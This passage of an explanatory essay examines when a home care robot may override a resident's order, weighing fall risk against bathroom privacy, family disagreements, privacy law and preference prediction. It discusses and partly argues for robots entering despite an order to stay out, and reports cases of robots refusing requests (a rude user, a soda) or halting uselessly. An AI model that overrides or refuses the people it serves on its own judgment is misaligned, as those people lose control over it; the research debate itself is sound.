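Milli and colleagues use this as a warning sign. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each one had it heard no other. One common way of estimating the weights should almost always lead it to follow a single order. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

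That estimate, which picks the weights that make her orders most likely, also led to the same actions when the robot was wrong about how reliably she chooses. But the simulated person gave orders in many different situations, and a robot that watches only a camera switch never sees that variety.

The trial period's weakness in a home is that, like a home trial of the robot's predictions, it would include few emergencies or none. If she does fall during it, a robot that obeys every order will leave her there. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. That is a good reason for the robot to knock before entering the bathroom, but it doesn't justify staying outside indefinitely.

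### Harm that nobody can undo

If a robot puts the wrong milk in someone's tea, she can tell it and it can make another cup. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that the chance to correct a mistake affects how much a robot should ask. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers, because acting and being corrected often taught it as much as asking would have. Asking first is more useful when nobody can reverse the action.

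A robot can ask for help when an outcome might be irreversible. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Xie and colleagues in which robots request assistance in situations they may not be able to get out of. But if a woman may have fallen in the bathroom, both waiting and entering can have irreversible results. Hours on the floor can kill her, and the robot can't undo having walked in on her.

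This makes "if in doubt, do nothing" a poor rule. KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with language models, scores the possible actions and keeps those that pass a threshold set from earlier examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the robot asks for help if several actions remain, and that the method's statistical guarantee assumes new situations resemble the earlier examples. A first emergency probably won't resemble them. According to *CoFineLLM* (2025), robots with this type of planner halt if none of the remaining actions is right. Halting is usually safe for a robot holding a knife, but a robot that halts outside the bathroom is just waiting.

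A better approach is to start with the steps that are easiest to undo. The robot can speak, knock and ring her phone, then open the door a little with its camera off and call again. Each step gives it more information before it does anything she might not forgive.

### Limits that no estimate can move

One wrong number can still make the calculation go badly wrong. Suppose a resident keeps pushing the robot away because its fan is noisy, and the robot misreads this and sets the penalty for a needless entry at 2,000 points. It would then wait until it was 95% sure of an emergency before entering. If she sometimes takes long baths, it might wait for an hour.

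Designers can guard against this by removing some options before the robot compares the rest. For the bathroom, two limits would prevent the worst mistakes:

- The absolute ban on filming there, described earlier, still applies.
- The robot never lets 30 minutes of silence pass without trying to reach a person, however much it thinks she values privacy.

Within these limits, her inferred preferences can decide whether the robot knocks after 15 minutes or 25, and whether it then goes in or phones someone. The limits also mean that a paramedic won't have a picture on the rare occasion when one would have helped. Probabilities can't settle whether she should be able to lift the second limit herself, because that is a question about consent.

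One variant of Derner's system forbids the robot from acting whenever the estimated chance of danger exceeds a cap, whatever the cost table recommends. This protects against a badly chosen cost, but the cap can still fail if the estimate is wrong. The ban on filming doesn't depend on an estimate, and the robot needs only a clock and a microphone to apply the 30-minute limit.

Fixed limits need exceptions too. The benchmark *LUDIUS* (2026) includes a rule that a robot must knock and get permission before it enters a closed private room. This is usually good manners, but an unconscious woman can't give permission, just as she couldn't assent to an emergency call under ALMI's original rule. The knocking rule therefore needs an exception for when the person doesn't respond.

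### Calling a person

Many care robots could not lift the resident or treat her injuries, so even if the robot goes in, it will have to call somebody. It is hard to call often enough to be useful without calling so often that people stop responding.

Jiang and colleagues trained a robot to decide when to call for help. The robot explores unfamiliar ground and sometimes gets stuck, and a remote supervisor can then show it where to go. It learned from records of earlier missions to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's help would add. It tends to call when it predicts little progress alone and a large gain from help.

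In the test, 20 people each supervised a four-legged Spot robot on three ten-minute missions. They also had to check pictures of objects the robot had found.

| | No alerts | Alerts by fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per mission | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

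The learned alerts were fewer and more useful, and participants found the work less demanding. Trust didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the pictures, which is encouraging for a care worker with a dozen residents to look after.

A late response matters much more in the bathroom than in this test, so whether a person can help depends on how soon she can get there. Suppose the robot has called out, heard nothing and put the chance of an emergency at 47%. A neighbour with a key would take five minutes. At 2 points a minute, the expected harm from that delay is 4.7 points, while the expected harm from going in immediately is 10.6 for the resident who guards her privacy. The neighbour is the better choice if a needless visit from her would do the resident less than about 11 points of harm. If the nearest carer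 is 40 minutes away, the expected harm from the delay alone is 37 points, and the robot should go in while it waits for her.

Jiang and colleagues point out that real people may delay or ignore alerts, whereas their simulated supervisors always responded at once. So a robot shouldn't assume it has handed over the problem when nobody has answered its call. It needs a second person to call and a set time to stop waiting for either of them. When someone does answer, the robot needs to tell them how long the door has been shut, whether the resident has responded, and that the resident had asked to be left alone.

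## What should the robot do when the people in the home disagree?

Several people usually care about what a robot does in a home. The resident has told it to stay out of the bathroom. Her daughter, who would have to look after her if she had a bad fall, wants it to check on her early, and the care worker may want something else. Even if the robot has estimated everyone's value weights perfectly, it still has to decide whose to use.

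The robot could blend the two people's weights. Suppose the mother has resident A's weights from the first section (0.6 for privacy) and the daughter has resident B's (0.2 for privacy). After twenty minutes, the mother's weights favour waiting and the daughter's favour going in. An equal blend gives privacy a weight of 0.4, and with the same scores the robot phones the neighbour, which is both women's second choice. It would do the same for any blend in which the daughter's share is between about a ninth and two-thirds. Neither woman's values determine that share, so even if phoning looks like a fair compromise, somebody has to decide how much say the daughter should have over whether the robot enters her mother's bathroom.

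### What older people and their carers said

ACCOMPANY, a European project that was developing a robot to help older people stay in their own homes, put questions like this to the people concerned. It held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 55 older people, 30 informal carers (such as relatives and friends) and 38 formal carers (paid professionals). The groups discussed four invented people:

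- Marie, 78, needs to move about so that her ulcers heal, but she resists the robot's encouragement and misleads her nurse about how much she moves.
- Frank, 89, is isolated. His daughter wants the robot to help him join an online fishing forum, and he isn't keen.
- Nina, 70, is rude to her daughter and carers, so her robot refuses to cooperate when she is rude.
- Louis, 75, often falls and usually gets up by himself. He doesn't let the robot tell his family. After one fall he lay on the floor for some time and got a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to help nurse him. They want the robot to report his falls and to stop him playing poker online.

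Draper, Sorell and colleagues report in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* that the older participants gave a lot of weight to autonomy. One said of older people that "if they say no it should be no". But they usually looked for a compromise before taking sides, such as Marie watching her television programme first and walking later. Many also thought it acceptable to put some pressure on Frank. One suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that he would come across the forum as if by chance, which is closer to trickery than to persuasion.

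The three groups of participants differed in how willing they were to give way. Older people tended to think that the older person's wishes should be followed if no compromise worked. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Formal carers were less willing to concede, partly because they had to divide their time fairly among many clients. Participants also doubted that a robot could persuade people the way a human carer does, and some worried that a machine that never gets tired would wear a person down.

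Louis's falls were the main exception to the priority of autonomy. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help if he stayed down, whatever he had told it. Participants would let him choose, within narrow limits, how long it waited, and perhaps whom it called, but would not let him turn the alert off. This supports a fixed limit like the 30 minutes of silence suggested earlier, though not that particular number. Draper and colleagues found no clear consensus among the older participants on when the robot should overrule him.

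The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out values they had already chosen, and recruited largely from the project's own panels of users. The participants were also talking about Louis, and someone who wants his robot to call for help might feel differently about her own. Louis's robot also has clear evidence that he has fallen. A robot outside a closed bathroom door may have no evidence except silence, so a similar rule would take away some of the resident's privacy even on days when nothing is wrong.

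### Less freedom now, more freedom later

Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, use the same focus groups to argue that carers may sometimes limit an older person's autonomy now to protect it later. If Louis lies on the floor all night, he could become too weak to live at home and lose many of the choices he now has, so an unwanted phone call might preserve much more of his freedom than it takes away.

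The argument works well for falls, because the restriction is brief and the loss could be permanent. But similar reasoning could justify forbidding the resident to take baths or use the stairs. A woman of ninety might reasonably prefer two years at home, living as she chooses, to four under supervision. To apply the argument to her, a robot would need to know how much she cares about her freedom next year compared with today, which is hard to infer from her behaviour.

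Jenkins and Draper also defend the interests of carers, which they think the literature on care robots neglects. What helps an older person may harm the people who look after her. Louis's refusal to let the robot report his falls made more work for his daughters-in-law, and his gambling could leave the family with debts. Jenkins and Draper would put a carer's interest in avoiding such debts above a fairly trivial interest, such as playing poker for fun. Some of the formal carers were more suspicious and pointed out that children may restrict a parent's spending to protect their inheritance.

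By this reasoning, the daughter's wishes about the bathroom should carry some weight, since she would have to help if her mother were injured. But privacy while undressed matters too, and Jenkins and Draper expect difficult borderline cases.

### Carers disagree with each other too

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes a study by Kim and colleagues of a dilemma much like the bathroom case. An older person needs a camera in the bathroom to detect falls but wants privacy. The medical staff were concerned about dignity and about respecting a request to stop filming. The caregivers thought they had to observe the person to do their job, even if this reduced the person's dignity and autonomy somewhat. A robot that learned what "the carers" wanted from the medical staff alone would behave quite differently from one that learned it from the caregivers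 alone.

Kim and colleagues used the results to design software that analyses how a person's joints move and doesn't store the camera data. This is a good answer to someone who fears that others will see the pictures, but a weaker one to a resident who objects to any machine in the room.

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* reports interviews with 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would walk residents to their therapy sessions. The value that came up most often was competence, meaning roughly that the robot should do its job properly. Everyone agreed that a resident could refuse to go, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first.

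Some residents wanted to make the trip back alone, but caregivers worried about accidents, and one argued that safety should come first because some residents can't judge the danger. The researchers suggest that the robot should try to negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify the staff. The staff, rather than the robot, would then decide whether to overrule the resident.

A robot outside the bathroom could do the same by staying out and telling the care worker that the door has been shut for twenty minutes. But the researchers also recommend asking residents for consent before sharing information about how they are. If the resident doesn't want anyone to know how long she spends in the bathroom, whether to notify the care worker is part of the dispute.

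### Letting reasons compete

Two recent methods let a robot settle some disagreements by calculation. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, use gradual argumentation, in which reasons support or attack the available options. Each option and each reason starts with a base score b between 0 and 1. To find its final strength, the robot first calculates

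E = (total strength of its supporters) − (total strength of its attackers)

and then

strength = b + (1 − b) · E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

strength = b − b · E² / (1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

Supporters push the strength towards 1 and attackers push it towards 0. The robot chooses the strongest option.

In the paper's example, a robot is testing how frail an older patient is. The caregiver wants to repeat any test that goes wrong, because the robot sometimes measures badly and because people deserve a second chance. The patient is short of time, so he doesn't want to repeat any tests. Every base score is 0.5, and each reason supports one option and attacks the other.

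For "repeat", E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The strength of "don't repeat" is 0.4, so the robot plans to repeat failed tests. Then the patient loses his balance during a standing test. This supports a new argument, that he may be at risk of falling, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. The risk of falling counts against repeating, so E for "repeat" drops to 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strengths are now 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot decides not to repeat failed tests.

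People can follow this calculation, see which reason made the difference, and add or change reasons without retraining anything. But the margin is tiny, and the base scores determine the result. If the caregiver's two reasons had started at 0.6 because the caregiver is the expert, "repeat" would have won by 0.505 to 0.495, even though the patient had just lost his balance. Civit and colleagues warn that scoring caregivers' reasons higher could systematically favour caregivers at the expense of the patient's autonomy.

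The number of reasons also affects the result. The caregiver was ahead at first only because the caregiver's side had two reasons and the patient's had one. If the patient had also said that he felt unwell, they would have tied. Suppose a resident's daughter wants the robot to enter the bathroom because her mother fell in March and because her mother never hears the phone. The mother gives one reason against it, that she wants to be left alone. With equal base scores, the daughter would win by 0.6 to 0.4. People who argue fluently would have an advantage over someone who just says no, though a plain "no" may be all a resident should need to say about her own bathroom.

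Civit and colleagues also tested every possible combination of the reasons in their example, with all base scores at 0.5. "Repeat" won in 1.6% of combinations when only the patient wanted to repeat a test, and in 13.4% when only the caregiver did. These figures count combinations, not real sessions, and most of the combinations include a risk of falling. Caution is sensible in a balance test, but because of how the designers connected the reasons, a patient who wants an accurate result would have little chance of persuading this robot.

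The researchers drew up the reasons with healthcare professionals and patients, but they have not yet tested the method in a real dispute. A later summary of the project, *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026), describes a way to calculate base scores from a person's own ranking of the reasons. This makes the scores more personal, but a ranking can't show whether the mother cares more about her strongest reason than the daughter cares about hers. The researchers still plan to run user studies and add explanations that would help people challenge the robot's decision.

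### Judging a request by the other person's standards

In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026), one robot negotiates with itself on behalf of two users. Alice, who is with a small child, has asked a robot in a shopping mall to take her to the bathroom urgently. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Both have already ranked, from 1 to 5, how much priority different kinds of people should get.

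| Who should get priority | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot makes offers on behalf of each user in turn, revealing one more of that user's circumstances each time. It scores each offer by the other user's ranks and accepts the offer only if it scores higher than everything the other user could say in their own favor.

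1. Bob interrupted, so his offer comes first: he is elderly. By Alice's ranks this is worth 2, while her own circumstances are worth 4 for the child plus 3 for urgency, or 7. The robot rejects the offer on her behalf.
2. Alice's first offer is that she has a small child. By Bob's ranks this is worth 5, and his own age is worth 4. The robot accepts on his behalf and continues to help Alice.

Bob has good reason to accept the result because he loses by his own standards. The exchange takes place inside the robot, so neither user learns about the other's circumstances from it.

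The order in which the robot reveals circumstances can matter. If it had mentioned Alice's urgency first, that would have scored 3 against Bob's 4. Bob had nothing left to reveal, so the negotiation would have ended without agreement. The robot would then have used a default rule such as first come, first served, and Alice would have kept it anyway.

Reichert and colleagues tested the method in simulation with ten fictional users. Each of the 45 pairs negotiated twice, with the roles swapped, and all 90 results matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand, which shows that the software follows its rules correctly. The robot generally responded within about 1.5 seconds, including around one second of start-up time, which is fast enough for a shopping mall. No real users took part, so we don't know whether people would consider the decisions fair.

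The method could help in a home where two people call for the robot at the same moment. It fits the bathroom dispute less well because Alice and Bob disagree about whom the robot should help first, while the mother and daughter disagree about what it should do to the mother. Ranking small children above old age doesn't help settle the second disagreement.

### Honest users and correct profiles

Both methods require people's preferences as input. In the balance test, the patient and the caregiver choose reasons from a prepared list before the session. In the other method, Alice and Bob enter their ranks in an app, though Reichert and colleagues would also let a robot learn a profile from feedback.

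People also have to answer honestly. Suppose Bob had the robot first and Alice interrupted. With his real ranks, he would give way to her child. If he gave elderly people a 5 and everyone else a 1, the robot would reject her offer on his behalf, and he would keep the robot under first come, first served. Reichert and colleagues limit cheating by having the robot verify some emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but nobody can check whether Bob's ranks are sincere. In the argumentation method, a caregiver could exaggerate how important a reason is, and Civit and colleagues suggest that a future version try to detect manipulation.

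Family members may be more honest than strangers in a mall, or they may just be more practised at getting what they want. Inferring the profiles from behaviour would make some lies harder, but it would introduce the errors described earlier. Even a small error could change the outcome. Suppose again that Bob had the robot first, and that it has inferred his rank for small children as 4 when it is really 5. Alice's offer now only equals his own, so the robot rejects it on Bob's behalf and stays with him, although he would have let her go first.

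In the original case, where Alice had the robot first, a designer who checked only the final decisions could miss the same error, because the default rule also favours her. It would be safer to show each user the inferred ranks and the resulting decision, and let them correct both.

A home robot would also misjudge some people's priorities more than others'. It sees the resident all day but may meet her daughter only on Sundays, when the daughter is worried and asking about falls. The robot could easily overestimate how much the daughter cares about safety relative to her other values, and then weigh that overestimate against what the resident wants.

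### Who gets a say?

Before either method starts, somebody has to decide whose reasons or ranks to include. When Louis's daughters-in-law took away his walking sticks to make him use a walking frame, most participants in the ACCOMPANY groups thought the daughters-in-law should have asked a doctor or other medical staff first. Many also said that his sons should deal with him, even though the daughters-in-law helped to look after him. Some pointed to the closer family tie, while others thought that he would listen more to his sons, or that it would be less awkward for a man to help him if he fell in the shower. A robot that gave the most say to whoever did the most caring would have gone against these views.

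People in the groups also gave more weight to an older person's choices when that person was of sound mind. But a robot shouldn't treat an unusual choice as proof that the resident can't decide.

Jenkins and Draper point out that a robot people can adjust will suit more households, but a domineering relative could take control of it. Fixing the robot's settings would prevent this, but then nobody could adapt it to the person it looks after. They recommend that everyone agree on the terms of use in advance, much as the makers of SLEEC rules consult the people affected before a robot goes into service.

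Some of the older participants thought that a person who accepts a robot should cooperate with it. Draper and colleagues think that neither the robot nor anyone else should force Marie to cooperate, but that the provider could reasonably take the robot away if she refused. How fair this is depends on whether she had a real choice about accepting the robot. One participant said she was assuming that nobody had told Marie to take the robot or go into care.

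An agreement could also give each person a say over different things. The daughter can decide whether the robot may call her at three in the morning, and the care worker can object to being filmed at work. As long as the resident can still make the decision herself, they should both have to ask her before shortening the time the robot waits outside the bathroom.

### When the robot takes somebody else's side

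People may react badly when a robot knows what they want and does what someone else wants. In *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, Civit, Stower and colleagues imagine a robot that serves food and drink at home. A nutritionist has told it that the user should have less sugar, but the user asks for a soda. If the robot refuses, she may lose trust in it, fetch the soda herself and ignore its advice from then on. If it obeys, her health may suffer. It could offer water instead, or report back to the nutritionist, who might agree to a few sodas a week.

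They list nine things a robot could do, including waiting for the users to agree, following the expert, looking for a middle option, taking turns and discussing the problem with everyone. Most of these suit a disagreement about sodas better than an emergency. There is no time for a family discussion when the bathroom door has been closed for twenty minutes, and taking turns would mean checking on the resident promptly after one fall but not after the next.

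The same researchers say we still don't know how trust and relationships change when a robot sides with one person. In the search mission described earlier, students sometimes trusted an adviser more when it adopted their priorities. But their priorities were competing with the adviser's own, not a relative's, and it might hurt more to learn that the robot is following your daughter's wishes. Jenkins and Draper cite a warning that older people may reject a robot altogether if they have less control over it. One formal carer in the focus groups had seen something similar with other aids that children forced on their parents.

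An explanation might help. Reichert and colleagues cite user studies in which people accepted an interruption more readily when they heard that it benefited another user. In the bathroom case, though, if the robot says "your daughter asked me to check", the resident learns why it is at the door but may feel that her daughter is spying on her. If the robot doesn't mention the daughter, the resident may think that it has ignored her order for no reason, and she won't know to raise the matter with her daughter. The daughter should know before she makes the request that the robot will tell her mother who made it.

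## Is it right to watch a person and act on a guess about their values?

Suppose the resident lives alone and nobody in her family disagrees with her. She could still object to the robot watching her to find out what she values, because it has to take away some of her privacy even to learn how much she cares about it. She could also object that the robot then acts on conclusions she may never have heard.

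### What a robot finds out by watching

To judge whether someone has been in the bathroom too long, a robot needs a record of how long her visits usually last. That record would also show if she started going eleven times a day instead of six, which can be a sign of infection or diabetes. She agreed to let the robot check for falls, but it now also holds medical information about her.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, call this problem inferential privacy. In their example, a robot notices a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and concludes that the user has diabetes. They think the main harm is that the robot draws and keeps this conclusion, because it may later act on it unasked or share it. A value profile is the same kind of conclusion. The inference that she would rather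 lie on the floor than let her neighbour see her is more intimate than anything the robot saw when she switched its camera off.

There is still a good case for watching. Human carers also watch, draw conclusions and talk to each other. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found many worries about health data, but also the argument that a robot may intrude less than a human carer because it has no personal involvement or interests. A resident who is ashamed of her incontinence pads might prefer a machine to be the one that notices them. A robot that learns nothing about her isn't neutral, because it has to fall back on somebody else's priorities.

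A human carer goes home and forgets most of what she saw, but a robot can keep records of three years of bathroom visits and share them in a second. The company behind the robot may also have interests, even if the robot has none.

One common answer is to keep the data inside the robot. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot study of a humanoid robot with 11 older adults and 9 family carers. They argue that the robot's language model should run locally, offline and behind several layers of encryption. This would keep the data from the manufacturer and most thieves, but it wouldn't stop the robot from drawing conclusions about the person, or from telling a daughter who asks how often her mother was up in the night. Another option is to blur the pictures, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this can destroy the context a robot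 needs to help at all.

Deleting data selectively is hard. Suppose the robot stores only the average length of her visits and how much they vary, and erases each visit's record once it has updated those two numbers. It then holds very little about her, but if she asks it to forget the week she had a stomach bug, it can't subtract that week because it no longer has the records. To delete selectively, it would have to store more about her. The problem is worse with neural networks, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing one conclusion without damaging the rest of what a system has learned is an open challenge.

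The robot could also ask first. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ethics code of the company that makes ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. In the code, the company promises that the robot will share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission, and that the company will make sure she understands what she is agreeing to. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, and the paper does not test whether the company follows the code.

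Permission to share data doesn't cover everything the robot might work out from it. Nobody can list those conclusions in advance, and asking a person for permission to work out whether she is incontinent reveals that the robot already suspects it. She can withdraw her consent later, but that won't take back what the robot has already told other people. She may also not feel free to withdraw it if her only alternative to the robot is a care home.

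Zhang and colleagues propose that the robot learn each user's boundaries. It would choose its behaviour to maximise, over time,

task reward − λ · C(situation, inference, action)

where C is the cost to the user's privacy and λ is how much she cares about privacy compared with getting things done. Unlike the earlier weighted sum, this formula counts what the robot has concluded as well as what it does. The cost also depends on context, following Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which information should flow according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. Her doctor may know about the infection, for instance, but not her neighbour. The robot would learn these norms from what the user says and does.

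The proposal is partly circular. The robot learns λ by observing her, so if she keeps hiding things from it, she keeps giving it information about what she hides. In the formula, the robot makes its inference before it chooses an action, so it must already have guessed that she has diabetes before it can weigh the harm of guessing. Zhang and colleagues report no experiment, and it is unclear whether such training would teach a robot not to draw conclusions about private matters or only not to reveal them.

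A safer design would start by assuming that she cares a lot about privacy and let her relax that assumption by saying so. Designers should also check how much watching her helps. A clock that starts when the bathroom door closes and resets when it opens needs no record of her past visits. Suppose her visits average 15 minutes instead of 10, with the same standard deviation of 5. A fixed limit of 20 minutes would then disturb her needlessly about once a day, while a robot that had learned her pattern could wait 25 minutes and disturb her about once a week. She could get most of that benefit by telling the robot that she usually takes 15 minutes.

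### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as health, preferences or behaviour. A value profile fits that definition. A company or care home that builds one needs a legal basis such as consent, which must be as easy to withdraw as to give. To use health data, it needs explicit consent or another specific justification, such as providing care. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, which would include many of the conclusions that worry Zhang and colleagues.

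Under the GDPR, the resident can also ask for a copy of her data, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. The law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision on the basis of consent or a contract, she can get a human review and contest the decision. It is unclear whether a robot walking into her bathroom counts as a significant effect, and a review the next morning can't undo the intrusion. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, so it is less clear whether it applies if she runs the robot herself and no data leave the house.

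Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not prohibit inferring someone's values, but a robot that used its profile of a lonely woman to talk her out of cancelling her subscription would come much closer to violating it.

### Predicting what a patient would want

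Even if the robot collected its evidence fairly, it would still be acting on a prediction of her choice, not the choice itself. Doctors face the same problem with patients who can no longer decide for themselves. In many countries, a relative or other surrogate must then apply the standard of substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this is the right thing to do.

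Surrogates are not very good at guessing what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates guessed their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin.

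Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule based on surveys of Americans, which used no information about the individual patients. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. On a somewhat easier set of situations, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

A surrogate can also predict accurately while knowing little about the patient. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether a stroke patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have done better. Across all four scenarios, the surrogates' agreement with the patients was poor once the researchers allowed for chance.

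The evidence is mixed on whether talking about these things in advance helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* describes similar findings among couples. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. The benefit may depend largely on whether people discuss the situation that later arises. For example, a resident who tells her robot that she values her independence gives it very little information about what to do when she doesn't answer.

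The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use a large survey of people's treatment preferences to predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. Critics replied that even a correct prediction doesn't respect the patient's autonomy if it is based on other people's answers.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version that learns from the patient herself. They would fine-tune a language model on her emails, health records, past treatment decisions and perhaps her answers to questions about trade-offs. The model, which they call a "digital psychological twin", would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be.

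Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not finished and formally tested a full prototype of their personalised predictor by April 2026, according to their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Simpler predictors do about as well as relatives. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6% of the time and were more accurate than the participants' own partners. Starke and Jox, who helped develop these models, had earlier criticised the personalised predictor. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* found that GPT-4 predicted treatment choices with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five of a person's answers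 to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

So a doctor who relied on any of these predictions would be wrong about roughly three patients in ten. That may still be better than relying on an exhausted relative who is no more accurate, or having nobody to ask.

### Would a correct guess respect her autonomy?

Some critics think an accurate guess isn't enough, because respecting someone means acting on the reasons she would have had. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives. If a grandfather told his family he would refuse a certain treatment, they can respect his wish without knowing his reasons.

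A patient may also object to the method itself, for example because she would hate anyone to infer her wishes from her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude particular sources or refuse the predictor altogether. This answers the objection well for people who are asked in time, but it is less helpful for anyone who lost the ability to decide before hearing of the predictor.

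*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma for the personalised predictor. If a patient has left clear evidence of what she wants, people can presumably read it for themselves, and if she hasn't, a model can't infer it from her emails about unrelated things. The same dilemma applies to the robot. If the resident has told it what to do after a fall, it doesn't need to guess, and if all it has is a month of camera switching, its guess is weak. Scattered evidence that no single person would piece together can still be useful, but a designer shouldn't expect much from it.

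Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, make the most important objection for a robot, which is that even a perfect prediction of a patient's choice would lack the authority of her own decision. When others must decide for a patient, what she has expressly decided usually comes before what they presume she would prefer. One reason is that her own statement is better evidence. The other, which Funer and Hempeler take from Buchanan and Brock, is that an advance directive (written instructions for a time when she can't decide) is "*performative*, not merely evidentiary". She makes a decision by signing it, much as a person creates an obligation by saying "I promise".

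A hospital would use a predictor only for patients who can't decide for themselves, but a home robot would use one every day on a woman sitting in the next chair. Guessing is harmless for small matters, such as where to put her mug, and she would find constant questions tiresome. For serious matters, the robot should ask her, even if it is a small inconvenience.

The closed bathroom door is an in-between case. After twenty minutes of silence, she may be unable to answer, like the patients in this debate, or she may just not have heard the robot. A prediction can help the robot decide what to do until she speaks, but the robot should stop relying on it as soon as she does. The robot's position is easier than a doctor's because if it goes in and she is conscious, she can send it out, whereas a doctor who wrongly withholds treatment may never get an answer.

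Her order to stay out was also an explicit decision, so it has more authority than anything the robot has inferred, though she may not have meant it to cover an emergency. Funer and Hempeler note that advance directives are often too vague for the situation or don't apply to it. They would rather use AI to help people write better directives than to predict what people would have written.

Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor draft a directive, which the person then edits and approves while she still can. A home robot could do the same, with a draft such as: "If I don't answer after 20 minutes, knock, then phone Mrs Ellis, then come in with your camera off." If the resident changes the neighbour's name and agrees to the rest, the guess has become her decision. But she might approve whatever the robot shows her, so it would be wise to offer two substantially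 different drafts.

Patients may view such predictions differently from their families. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they learned that relatives often don't know their wishes. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme in the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. A designer who asked only the daughters what they wanted from a robot would get a one-sided answer.

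### When people have learned to expect too little

The argument so far has assumed that the resident's wishes deserve respect if the robot can find them out. But suppose her carers have walked into the bathroom without knocking for years, and she has stopped objecting. A robot that watches her will infer that she gives privacy little weight, and it will also walk in without knocking.

Philosophers call a preference like hers adaptive, because it has adjusted to what she can get. Martha Nussbaum developed the idea in writing about women in India who had come to accept domestic violence or lower pay than men as normal. If such preferences count in full, the worse people have treated someone, the less a robot owes her. Dependence can have the same effect, since a woman who fears losing her only helper may agree to anything it does.

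But somebody has to decide which preferences are adaptive, and that person may be wrong or condescending. A woman of ninety who says she doesn't need much may simply be content. Some adaptation is also sensible. If she can no longer climb the stairs and has come to love the ground floor, it would be odd for a robot to insist that she misses her upstairs bedroom.

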